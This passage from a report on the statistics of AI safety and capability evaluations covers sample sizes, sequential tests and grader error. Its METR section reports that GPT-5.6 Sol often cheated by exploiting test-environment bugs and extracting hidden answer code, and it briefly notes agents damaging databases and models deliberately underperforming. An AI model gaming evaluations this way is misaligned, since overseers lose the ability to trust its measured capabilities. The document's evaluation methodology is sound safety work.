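Kaur's choice of a model half as harmful as the alternative also affects the odds, but the difficulty with rare harms doesn't depend much on it. If the alternative is instead a model that never produces harmful outputs, 520 clean trials give odds of about 186 to 1 when p is 1%, up from 14 to 1. When p is 0.1%, the odds are still only 1.7 to 1, and the boundary moves only from 1 in 72,000 to about 1 in 144,000.

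Kaur also finds the harm rate at which one observed harm is as strong evidence as a clean result. If one model is half as harmful as the other, the more harmful model's rate at this point is roughly ln 2/n for n trials, or 1 in 750 for 520 trials. Below that rate, one harm is stronger evidence than a clean result. For example, if the more harmful model's rate is 0.1%, a single harm in 520 trials favors that model by 1.54 to 1, while a clean result favors the safer one by only 1.3 to 1.

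Above the crossing rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harm. Once p exceeds about 1 in 375, though, even one harm in 520 trials favors the safer model. If p is 1%, for example, the more harmful model would produce about five harmful outputs on average and the safer one two or three, so a single harm favors the safer model by almost 7 to 1.

The argument so far concerns a choice between two rates. Kaur agrees that one reproduced success is strong evidence against the claim that a model cannot do something at all, but that a run with no successes is barely evidence for that claim if success would be very rare anyway.

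### False clearances and an audit of eight test suites

Suppose testers clear a model whenever they see no harmful outputs. If the true rate is above the threshold, every clean result is a false clearance. Kaur calculates how often this happens:

| True rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
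| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A test with 520 prompts very reliably detects a capability if the model succeeds on 1 in 100 attempts, but misses it more than half the time if the model succeeds on 1 in 1,000. To keep the chance of wrongly clearing the model below 5%, testers need 299 prompts at the higher rate and 2,995 at the lower.

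Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven have at least 299 prompts, but none has 2,995. The largest, a version of SafetyBench, has 2,100. She also calculated each suite's power to detect a difference between two models whose rates of harm are 1% and 0.5%. Power ranged from 14.9% for XSTest, which has 250 prompts, to 59.3% for SafetyBench. Testers would need about 3,679 prompts per model to reach 80% power. A suite can therefore be large enough to put an upper bound on one model's rate of harm but too small to compare two models.

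Kaur's audit compares the suites only by number of prompts, using harm rates she assumes, so it doesn't assess their quality. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts check whether models refuse harmless requests, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions.

Kaur's boundary also depends on independent trials and a fixed scoring rule. A stricter rule counts more outputs as harmful, which raises p and can lift a category above the boundary. Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence than a fixed set of prompts. In Kaur's hypothetical red-team campaign, experts trying to make a model misbehave would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign would favor "acceptable" by 9 to 1. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean trials to match that if the harm rate were 1 in 1,000. The testers would still have to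 measure their 90% success rate on a positive control.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to deal with the shortage of successes. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, then sample answers from the altered model. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to the probability that the original model would produce it divided by the probability that the altered model would. Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all samples estimates the original model's rate of harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000, whereas finding no harmful answers in 500 ordinary samples would only give an upper bound of 0.6%.

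Kaur's boundary does not apply to this method, because the samples come from an altered version of the model with a higher rate. However, the method requires access to the model's internals. Each estimate also applies to only one prompt, and rewording a prompt can change the rate by several orders of magnitude. If the altered version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the original can give, the estimate will probably be too low. Altering activations can also overcome a refusal more easily than a lack of skill, so the method may be less useful for deciding whether a model can do something.

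### Clustering and effective sample size

Test suites often contain families of prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Attempts within a family are therefore correlated, just like repeated attempts at one task. The same correction applies, which is to divide the number of attempts by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family.

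With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 520 prompts are worth about 153 independent ones, and a run with no successes gives an upper bound of about 1.9% instead of 0.57%. Kaur warns that using 153 in the exact formula is only an approximation. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from family to family. With the same correlation, it gives a bound of about 1.2%. If all prompts in a family always had the same result, the 520 prompts would be worth only about 21 independent ones, and the bound would be about 13%.

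Testers cannot tell from a clean run which of these bounds is right. Every family has the same result, so there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation. They must estimate it from other data, such as Khurdi's. He gave AI agents 20 tasks in simulated business databases, repeated each task 8 to 32 times, and compared the databases before and after to find damage. The correlation within a task was about 0.12 in the models used to develop the test and 0.21 in the later ones. With a correlation of 0.21, the 320 attempts in a test of 20 tasks with 16 attempts each give about as much information as 77 independent attempts.

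Repeating a task still helps show what a model does on that task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage on only one of Khurdi's tasks, in 5 of 32 runs. At that rate, a single run misses the problem 84% of the time, and testers need about 18 runs to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Across the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage during development, a single run missed it 80% of the time on average. Khurdi designed the tasks so that damage would be neither very rare nor certain, so these figures don't show how common such problems are in real use. Testers who want to put an upper bound on the average rate over many tasks usually learn more from adding a new task than from repeating an old one.

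The same issue affects human red-teaming. According to Kaur, an expert who sends a model a hundred prompts, each based on the last response, has run only one trial. An independent repetition would start from the beginning, with a different expert or at least without using anything learned the first time.

Kaur uses Anthropic's Claude 2, released in 2023, to show how a result can be hard to interpret when it is unclear what is being counted. Anthropic tested the model on 328 prompts and reported four cases in which it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. If each prompt counts as one trial, the 95% confidence interval for the harmful rate is 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2%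 of the total.

Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for a claim about deployment. Testers also can't treat the 1,640 responses as independent. Anthropic noted that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of the responses to it, far more often than the average prompt did.

### Negative findings from tests that were too small

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, checked published evaluations that reported the absence of a dangerous capability. They conclude that several widely cited ones were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the policy claims that accompanied them. Their own method starts from the assumption that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and requires the data to reject it. (They also offer a version that can stop early.)

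A test with enough attempts for zero successes to be convincing can still fail many systems that are below the threshold. With a threshold of 1%, 299 attempts without a success are enough to clear a system while limiting false clearances to 5%. But a system with a true success rate of 0.5% would pass this test only 22% of the time. To clear that system at least 80% of the time with the same limit on false clearances, testers need about 1,940 attempts and must allow up to 12 successes.

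Testers make a related mistake when they treat "no significant difference" as proof that there is no important difference. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers experiments on whether AI helps people cause harm, recommends an equivalence test instead. Such a test supports a claim of safety only if the data show that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

### A proposal for certification

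In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound was no higher than the acceptable rate. They model this on aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours. They apply the same number to a car's automatic emergency braking, but as a worked example rather than a test of a real system.

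Verifying a failure rate of one in a billion with the exact formula would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. Levy and Perl's method is meant to avoid this. It makes many small random changes to an input and records how confident the system is in its top wrong answer each time, rather than only whether it failed. If these scores follow a normal curve, the curve can be used to estimate how often a wrong answer would win, even if none did in the test. The estimate depends on the curve's shape at scores high enough for a wrong answer to win, where there may be no data.

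The normal curve often does not fit when the system is a language model and the changes are random typing errors, and the formal guarantee does not hold in those cases. Levy and Perl cite tests in which the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact values. An error of that size is acceptable for the rates of about 94% in those tests, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

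The method combines results from many inputs using Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of bounded scores but gives wide error limits. For 520 attempts without a success, it gives an upper bound of 5.4% on the success rate, while the exact bound is 0.57%. Reducing the error to one in a billion at 99% confidence would take more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is conservative and may prevent developers from certifying systems that are safe enough.

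Their certificate also assumes that failures are random and excludes deliberate attacks. A capability threshold for weapons or hacking concerns people who choose their prompts deliberately and keep trying, so a bound on random failures would not cover them. The rule that an authority must publish the acceptable rate before testing could still apply.

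## Stopping rules and repeated tests

The calculations so far assume that testers fix the number of attempts before they start. But testers may instead check the results as they go and stop once the results look good enough. Suppose the threshold is a 10% success rate. Testers recalculate the 95% upper confidence bound after every attempt and clear the system as soon as the bound falls below 10%. They can clear it after 29 straight failures, after 46 attempts with one success, after 61 with two, and so on.

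A system exactly at the threshold has a 4.7% chance of passing at attempt 29. If it doesn't pass then, it can still pass at attempt 46, which raises the total chance to 7.2%. By attempt 103 the total is 12.4%, although the testers labeled each bound 95%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who never stops checking in this way is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, which here would mean clearing a system that is at the threshold.

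Looking at the results does no harm unless it creates an extra chance to pass. If the plan is to run 299 attempts and withhold clearance after any success, testers can look as often as they like. But if they respond to a success by adjusting the prompts, calling the first run a pilot, and starting again, they give the system another chance to pass. A system with a 1% success rate has a 5% chance of passing each run, so its chance of passing at least one of five runs is about 22%.

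One remedy is to plan a few looks at the data and apply a stricter test at each. With five equally spaced looks, an uncorrected two-sided test at the 5% level gives a false positive about 14% of the time. Pocock's method, which comes from clinical trials, brings this back to 5% by testing at about the 1.6% level at each look. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to records of 206 vision-language models. One of its stopping rules ends a test once there is enough confidence that the score is above or below a threshold. Accepting an error of 2.5 points either way reduced the number of test items needed by 80%. This version of the method assumes that scores roughly follow a normal curve, so it is unsuitable when successes are very rare.

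### Wald's sequential test

The statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test, which allows a check after every attempt. Wald (1992) sets out the method in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, a reprint of a paper from the 1940s. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces his work to a problem at the US government's wartime Statistical Research Group at Columbia University.

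Testers first choose two success rates to tell apart, such as 1%, which they consider dangerous, and 0.1%, which they consider safe. They then keep a running likelihood ratio. After s successes and f failures, it is

Λ = (0.01/0.001)ˢ × (0.99/0.999)ᶠ

Each success multiplies the ratio by 10, and each failure reduces it by about 0.9%. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm at the safe rate and β the acceptable chance of a false clearance at the dangerous rate, the testers stop at one of two boundaries:

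- They clear the system when Λ falls to β/(1 − α) or below.
- They rule the capability in when Λ reaches (1 − β)/α or more.

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are 1/19 and 19. If there are no successes, the likelihood ratio reaches the lower boundary after ln 19 / ln(0.999/0.99) failures, which rounds up to 326. A single success doesn't end the test, but it adds ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 254, to the number of failures required.

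| Successes so far | Failures needed to clear the system | Most failures at which the latest success gives a rule-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 326 | none possible |
| 1 | 580 | none possible |
| 2 | 835 | 183 |
| 3 | 1,089 | 437 |

Wald's boundaries are approximate because the ratio usually jumps past a boundary. In this example, a system at 1% is falsely cleared in about 5.1% of tests, and a system at 0.1% causes a false alarm in about 2.3%. Moving the lower boundary to 1/20 guarantees at most 5% false clearances and takes six more failures.

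A fixed test that keeps both errors within 5% needs 628 attempts and allows up to two successes. If the true rate is 0.1%, Wald's test takes about 415 attempts on average, roughly a third fewer. Similarly, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim that their sequential version needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with the same power needs fewer attempts on average than Wald's at either of the two chosen rates.

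The size of the saving depends on which test Wald's is compared with, though. For a system that never succeeds, Wald's test takes 326 attempts, while a simple clean-run test, which allows no successes, takes 299. The extra attempts let Wald's test tolerate an occasional success. A system with a 0.1% success rate would fail the clean-run test about 26% of the time.

Some tests are also much longer than the average. About 7% of tests on a system with a rate of 0.1% would still be running after 628 attempts, and Wald's test has no maximum length. A developer with a release date can set a maximum, but must then treat an unfinished test as undecided. The rates between 0.1% and 1% form an indifference zone. The attempts must again be independent.

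### Tests that stay valid at any stopping time

Testers can check the results as often as they like and still limit the chance of falsely clearing a system, because the likelihood ratio behaves like money in a fair game. Suppose a tester starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the system's success rate is at least 1%. Each time the system fails, the tester's money grows by about 0.9%, and each time it succeeds, the tester loses 90% of it. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the tester breaks even on average, and at higher rates the tester loses on average. So if the claim is true, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can stop at any time, for any reason, and clear the system if the money has reached $20, which takes 332 failures if the system never succeeds.

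Statisticians call a running total of this kind an e-process. Its expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time if the hypothesis being tested is true. Testers reject the hypothesis when the total reaches 1/α, which keeps the chance of rejecting a true hypothesis at or below α even if they decide when to stop after seeing the data. They can also change the size of their bets as they learn, provided they set each bet before seeing its result.

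Researchers have begun to use these methods on language models. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses Wald's test to calculate how many tokens it takes to show that one model predicts text better than another. *CELEUS* (2026) builds confidence intervals from e-processes, so evaluators can update an interval after every graded answer and stop when it is narrow enough. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer graded answers than the methods it was compared with. The saving is in grading, because the model still has to answer every question in the pool.

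*CELEUS* also widens its margin of error to account for the difference between the question pool and the wider range of questions it represents. For scores from 0 to 100%, if this allowance uses half of a 5% error limit, a pool of 500 questions adds 6.6 points in each direction, even when evaluators grade every answer. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 22,000 questions. A test that stops early on a small pool may therefore measure the capability only roughly, even if it measures performance on the pool precisely.

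Zhou and colleagues let auditors choose which cases to examine as well as when to stop. The auditor looks for a weak spot, meaning a group of inputs on which the system performs below a target. In one experiment, an auditor that already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove it existed. Passing a system took longer, because Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used up a preset budget. Auditors with poor search strategies often passed systems that had a real weak spot. These passes were statistically correct, because those audits would not have found the weak spot, but someone could easily mistake a pass for proof that the system had none.

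In a capability test, the auditor would search for prompts that get the system to succeed at a dangerous task. An anytime-valid method lets the auditor stop as soon as the evidence for a crossing is strong enough, but a finding of no crossing still depends on how well the auditor searched.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) defends a Bayesian approach that doesn't correct for peeking. Testers combine the data with a prior opinion about the success rate, and the result depends only on that prior and the likelihood of the data, so the reason for stopping is irrelevant. For example, 326 failures give the same likelihood ratio whether or not the testers planned to stop there. But Bayesian probabilities are right on average over systems whose success rates follow the prior, while an anytime-valid test limits the chance of falsely clearing any given system at or above the threshold. A regulator who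 distrusts the developer's prior has good reason to ask for an anytime-valid test. *Knowing When to Stop* also warns that choosing test items in response to earlier results, or a change in the model during the test, can invalidate the decision to stop.

### Several thresholds at once

A developer usually tests a model against several thresholds, and whether the developer needs to correct for running multiple tests depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose it will claim that a model is below all five of its thresholds only if the model passes a separate test for each, with a 5% limit on false clearances per test. If the model has crossed one of the thresholds, it will pass the test for that threshold at most 5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other four tests as well cannot make a false clearance more likely, so no correction is needed.

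In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger proposed that when a product's quality depends on several measurements, the buyer should accept it only if every measurement passes its own test. Dobson and Murphy (2022), in *Controlling the Alpha Risk of Multiple Equivalence Tests*, call this the intersection-union principle. Good products fail more often under this rule. If each of five independent tests would clear a safe model 80% of the time, the model passes all five only 33% of the time. For a safe model to pass all five 80% of the time, each test needs a power of about 96%.

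False positives become more likely if the developer tests for several crossings and announces one as soon as any test is positive. If a model sits exactly at 20 thresholds, which doesn't count as crossing them, at least one of 20 independent tests at the 5% level would be positive 64% of the time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives drug companies a similar warning about trials that measure many outcomes in *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022). But when a drug must succeed on every outcome, the FDA recommends testing each one at the usual level.

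The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall error rate within 5% across five tests, each test uses a 1% significance level. This works however the tests are related, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

The Simes correction is less strict than Bonferroni. Testers calculate a p-value for each threshold, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the model had not crossed that threshold. They conclude that the model has crossed at least one of the m thresholds if, for any i, the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × 5%/m. With five tests, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. If the p-values are 1.2%, 1.8%, 15%, 40% and 70%, Bonferroni detects no crossing because the smallest is above 1%, but Simes detects one because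 the second smallest is below 2%. Simes requires the tests to be independent or positively related in certain ways, and it doesn't identify which threshold the model has crossed.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi include both the Simes and Bonferroni corrections for evaluators who test several capabilities. Their tests presume that each capability is present, so a plain Simes rejection would show only that at least one is absent, which does not justify clearing a model on all of them. Bonferroni can support separate clearances while limiting the chance of any false clearance to 5%. According to *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024), researchers need no correction if they make a separate claim about each hypothesis and no joint claim. That position is consistent, but a developer who publishes five separate clearances should expect readers to treat them as a joint claim.

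Correcting for multiple tests reduces false alarms but makes the tests miss more real crossings. A developer who treats an alarm only as a reason to investigate further may therefore reasonably skip the correction.

### A series of releases

Even if the chance of falsely clearing each model is limited to 5%, the chance of falsely clearing at least one grows as a developer tests more models that have crossed the threshold. Suppose a developer releases ten models that are exactly at the threshold, which counts as crossing it, and tests each independently with a 5% chance of false clearance. The chance of at least one false clearance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If only three of the ten are at the threshold and the rest are below it, the chance is about 14%, because a model below the threshold cannot be falsely cleared.

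The ten tests may also share a flaw, such as clumsy instructions. Their errors would then tend to occur together, so the developer might correctly clear every model or hardly any. Comparing each model only with its predecessor adds a risk of gradual drift.

If one false clearance could cause irreversible harm, the developer can limit the chance of any false clearance across the whole series of releases. To keep that chance below 5% over ten releases, a Bonferroni correction sets the limit for each at 0.5%. With a threshold of a 1% success rate, this raises the requirement from 299 straight failures to 528, so a limit ten times as strict takes less than twice as many attempts. A developer who doesn't know how many models it will release can allow 2.5% for the first, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous limit for each one after that. The total never exceeds 5%, and the tenth model needs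 988 straight failures.

### The highest score among snapshots

Anthropic reports the highest score among a model's training snapshots, which it describes as a way to estimate the model's "capability ceiling". Suppose testers run 100 attempts on each of five snapshots, and the threshold is again 10%. As in the first worked example, they clear a snapshot at four successes or fewer and rule the capability in at 16 or more.

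If the testers clear the model only when the highest score is four or fewer, every snapshot must pass. A snapshot at the threshold passes 2.4% of the time, so the chance of a false clearance is no higher than that, and this rule-out needs no correction for repeated tests. However, the rule often fails to clear safe models. If all five snapshots have a true rate of 3%, they all pass only about 37% of the time, compared with 82% for a single snapshot.

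The highest score among several snapshots is misleading as evidence that a system has crossed the threshold. A snapshot with a true success rate of exactly 10% reaches 16 successes about 4% of the time, but the chance that at least one of five such snapshots does so is about 18%. Testers who want to confirm a crossing can retest the highest-scoring snapshot and use only the new attempts to decide.

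Opus 5 scored 0.802 on a virology task, just above the limit of 0.80, but this was the highest score among several snapshots, and luck in choosing among them could easily account for the extra 0.002. That possibility is little reason to relax a precaution, but it makes the score poor evidence that the model truly passed the limit. Using the highest score also biases comparisons between models, because a developer that tests eight snapshots of one model and three of another gives the first more chances at a high score.

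## Errors made by the grader

Every calculation so far has assumed that the count of successes is correct. But graders make mistakes, which can make a system appear to be on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 5%, and the grader marks 600 of 10,000 attempts as successes. The measured rate is 6%, so the system appears to have crossed the threshold.

The grader flags 90% of real successes (its true-positive rate) and 5% of real failures (its false-positive rate). If 118 of the attempts really succeeded, the grader would flag about 106 of them and 494 of the 9,882 failures. That adds up to the 600 flags, so the true success rate is about 1.2%, less than a quarter of the threshold.

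Missed successes cause the opposite error. If a grader never marks a failure as a success but catches only half of the successes, a system that succeeds 8% of the time will appear to succeed 4% of the time, and the testers may falsely clear it. A run of 520 attempts in which the grader marks no successes is also weaker evidence of a low success rate, because the upper confidence bound on the true rate doubles from 0.57% to 1.15%.

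### Correcting the flagged rate

Let q be the flagged rate, t the true-positive rate, f the false-positive rate and p the true success rate. Flags come from real successes and from failures, so

q = pt + (1 − p)f

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the example, this is (0.06 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1.2%. If the false-positive rate is 4% instead of 5%, the answer nearly doubles to 2.3%. At 1%, the answer is 5.6%, which is above the threshold. At 7%, the formula gives −1.2%, which is impossible, so chance or a wrong error rate must have distorted the testers' figures. The true-positive rate matters much less here. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raises the answer only from 1.2% to 1.3%.

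Testers need a precise estimate of the false-positive rate when successes are rare. If they check 100 failures and find the grader marked 5 as successes, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from zero to 4.9%.

People can also check every flagged attempt, which in the example means reviewing 600 attempts instead of 10,000. If the reviewers are reliable, this removes the false positives, but it does not find the successes that the grader missed. To estimate how many it missed, the reviewers also have to check a random sample of the unflagged attempts.

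### A test that allows for the grader's errors

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds these corrections into a test that certifies whether a model's failure rate is below a limit, using a language model as the grader. The same mathematics applies to a capability test, where the limit is on the model's rate of success at a dangerous task.

To estimate a grader's error rates, people label a small set of attempts, and the grader marks the same ones. Suppose the grader marks 9 of the 10 real successes and 50 of the 1,000 real failures as successes. The estimated true-positive and false-positive rates are then 90% and 5%.

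The testers then convert the threshold p₀ into the flagged rate they would expect from a system exactly at the threshold:

q₀ = f + (t − f)p₀

For a threshold of 5%, this is 9.25%. Next, they subtract an allowance for chance to get the cutoff:

c = q₀ − 1.645 √( q₀(1 − q₀)/n + p₀² t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − p₀)² f(1 − f)/n₀ )

Here n is the number of attempts that only the grader marks, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of real successes and failures in the human-labeled set. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large set, and the other two account for uncertainty about the grader's error rates. With 10,000 attempts, the cutoff is 7.8%, so the testers would clear a system with a flagged rate of 6%.

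If they had estimated the same error rates from 10 successes and only 100 failures, the cutoff would be 5.7%, and they could not clear the system. Running more attempts would not help much, because even an unlimited number would raise the cutoff only to about 5.8%.

Feng and colleagues prove that the chance of a false clearance is at most 5% plus a term that shrinks as both sets grow. That term can be large when the human-labeled set contains few real successes. Suppose a system's success rate is exactly at the 5% threshold, and people label 200 of its attempts, 10 of which are successes. The grader catches 90% of successes and never flags a failure. It has a 35% chance of catching all 10, in which case the formula makes no allowance for missed successes. After 10,000 more attempts, the testers would clear the system about three times in four. The overall chance of a false clearance is therefore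 about 26%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for rare events, and suggest exact confidence bounds as a future improvement.

### What the experiments found

In simulations with a threshold of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 grader labels, the method kept the rate of false certifications at about the intended 5%. It did the same on public collections of toxic comments and hate speech, where small language models classified the comments and a larger one graded the classifications. A third experiment used answers from Alpaca-7B, a chat model, with graders of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. With good graders, the method certified acceptable models considerably more often than a test using the human labels alone.

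A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did better still, especially with poor graders. It starts from the success rate in the human-labeled set and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the grader's flag rates in the large and small sets. Feng and colleagues argue that their method is easier to interpret because it shows what kind of mistakes the grader makes. Neither method did as well as a test given the grader's true error rates, so performance depends heavily on how well testers can estimate those rates.

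One case from the hate-speech experiment shows how a small human-labeled set can mislead. The classifier was wrong 41% of the time, well above the 30% threshold. In the human-labeled set of 25 comments, the grader wrongly flagged 9 of the 17 correct classifications, so its false-positive rate was estimated at 53%. This raised the cutoff to about 46%. The grader flagged 44.7% of the large set, which was below the cutoff, so the test certified the classifier. The correction formula estimates the true error rate at −17%, an impossible value that should have made testers suspicious.

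In another sample of 25, by contrast, the human labels happened to include only 3 errors. A test based on those labels alone would have certified the same classifier, but the test using the grader correctly did not.

### When human labels alone are better

When both sets are large, using the grader gives a higher chance of clearing a safe system than using the human labels alone only if

(t − f)² > [ p₀² t(1 − t)/p + (1 − p₀)² f(1 − f)/(1 − p) ] / [ p(1 − p) ]

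The left-hand side is 0.72 for a grader with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If the threshold is 25% and the system's true success rate is 15%, the right-hand side is 0.54, so the grader helps. If the threshold is 5% and the true rate is 1.2%, the right-hand side is more than 5, so the testers would do better to ignore the grader. Even with no false positives, the grader would have to catch about 95% of successes to be worth using.

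In that second case, people could label 124 independent attempts and clear the system if they found no more than two successes. This would limit false clearances to 5% and clear a system with a true success rate of 1.2% more than 80% of the time. An automatic grader can mark far more attempts than people, but a few reliable labels may be more useful when successes are rare. That assumes people can recognize a success, which may be difficult for a task such as designing a new molecule.

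### Errors that differ between calibration and test

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates in the human-labeled set and the real test. Suppose testers estimate a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% from an older model's attempts. The new model solves tasks in unfamiliar ways, so the grader catches only 60% of its successes. Its failures are also more obvious, so the grader flags only 1% of them as successes. If the new model succeeds 8% of the time, the grader flags 5.7% of its attempts, and the correction turns this into an estimated success rate of 0.8%. The testers would clear the model even though its true success rate is well above the 5% threshold.

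Testers can reduce this risk by labeling a random sample of the new model's own attempts. They should also keep the grader and its instructions fixed, because Feng and colleagues found that changing the grader's prompt changed both error rates. If testers choose among several graders, they need to use separate data for that choice, since the grader that looks best on the human-labeled set may do so by chance. Mistakes can also cluster by task, which reduces the effective sample size, as it does with repeated attempts.

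Testers sometimes know from experience that a grader's error rates lie within a range. Restricting the estimates to that range makes the test more likely to clear a safe system. If the range is wrong, however, the test may clear unsafe systems more often than its limit on false clearances allows.

### When the scoring rule is in dispute

Human labels can correct a grader only if people agree on what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, faced a less clear-cut case when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

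METR measures a model's time horizon. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent would be expected to succeed half the time. It describes the difficulty of tasks, and the agent itself may work much faster or slower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve to the results. On a logarithmic time scale, a curve of this type has the form

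p = 1 / (1 + (T/H)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people T hours, H is the 50% time horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task does not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. The estimated time horizon depended on what METR did with those attempts:

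| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that the lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is more than 20 times as long as the lowest.

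An invented example shows why the estimates can differ so much. If b is 0.6 and an agent succeeds at 45% of 16-hour tasks, the curve gives a time horizon of about 11 hours. If a new scoring rule raises the agent's success rate on those tasks to 85%, the time horizon rises to about 290 hours, even if the test contains no tasks that long. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.

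Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model does the work as instructed, but it can understate the ability of a model that could have solved the task honestly. Discarding attempts in which the model cheated avoids guessing, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of software engineering. In a test of hacking ability, though, finding and exploiting a bug in the environment could itself be evidence of the capability.

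The best rule therefore depends on the threshold claim, and testers should choose it before they see the results. Relabeling the same attempts more carefully would not settle the question. METR could learn more by fixing the bugs and running the tasks again, or by changing the instructions, since it believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. (A model can also deliberately do worse than it could, which is a separate problem.)

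### Which thresholds the range could decide

If a regulator defined capability thresholds in hours, which OpenAI does not, each scoring rule would support the verdict shown in the table. Only a point estimate is available for the last column.

| Threshold | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating discarded | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | Above | Above | Above |
| 24 hours | Undecided | Undecided | Above |
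| 100 hours | Below | Undecided | Above |

The results support a rule-in at 2 hours under all three rules for scoring cheating, unless METR missed a lot of it. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then review, but any cheating this process misses still counts as success. At 100 hours, each rule leads to a different conclusion. No threshold allows a rule-out under all three rules, because the time horizon has no usable upper limit when cheating counts as success.

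METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Together these suggested that the model was not far ahead of existing ones. The conclusion may well be right, but the time horizon measurement contributed little to it.

A wide interval can be good enough when the threshold is far away. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end is almost five times the lower, but METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessors. If a regulator had set a threshold at 100 hours, the whole interval would have been far below it.

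By early 2026, the upper end of METR's time horizon estimates was hard to establish even without a dispute over cheating. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can solve and others that it can't, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks available.

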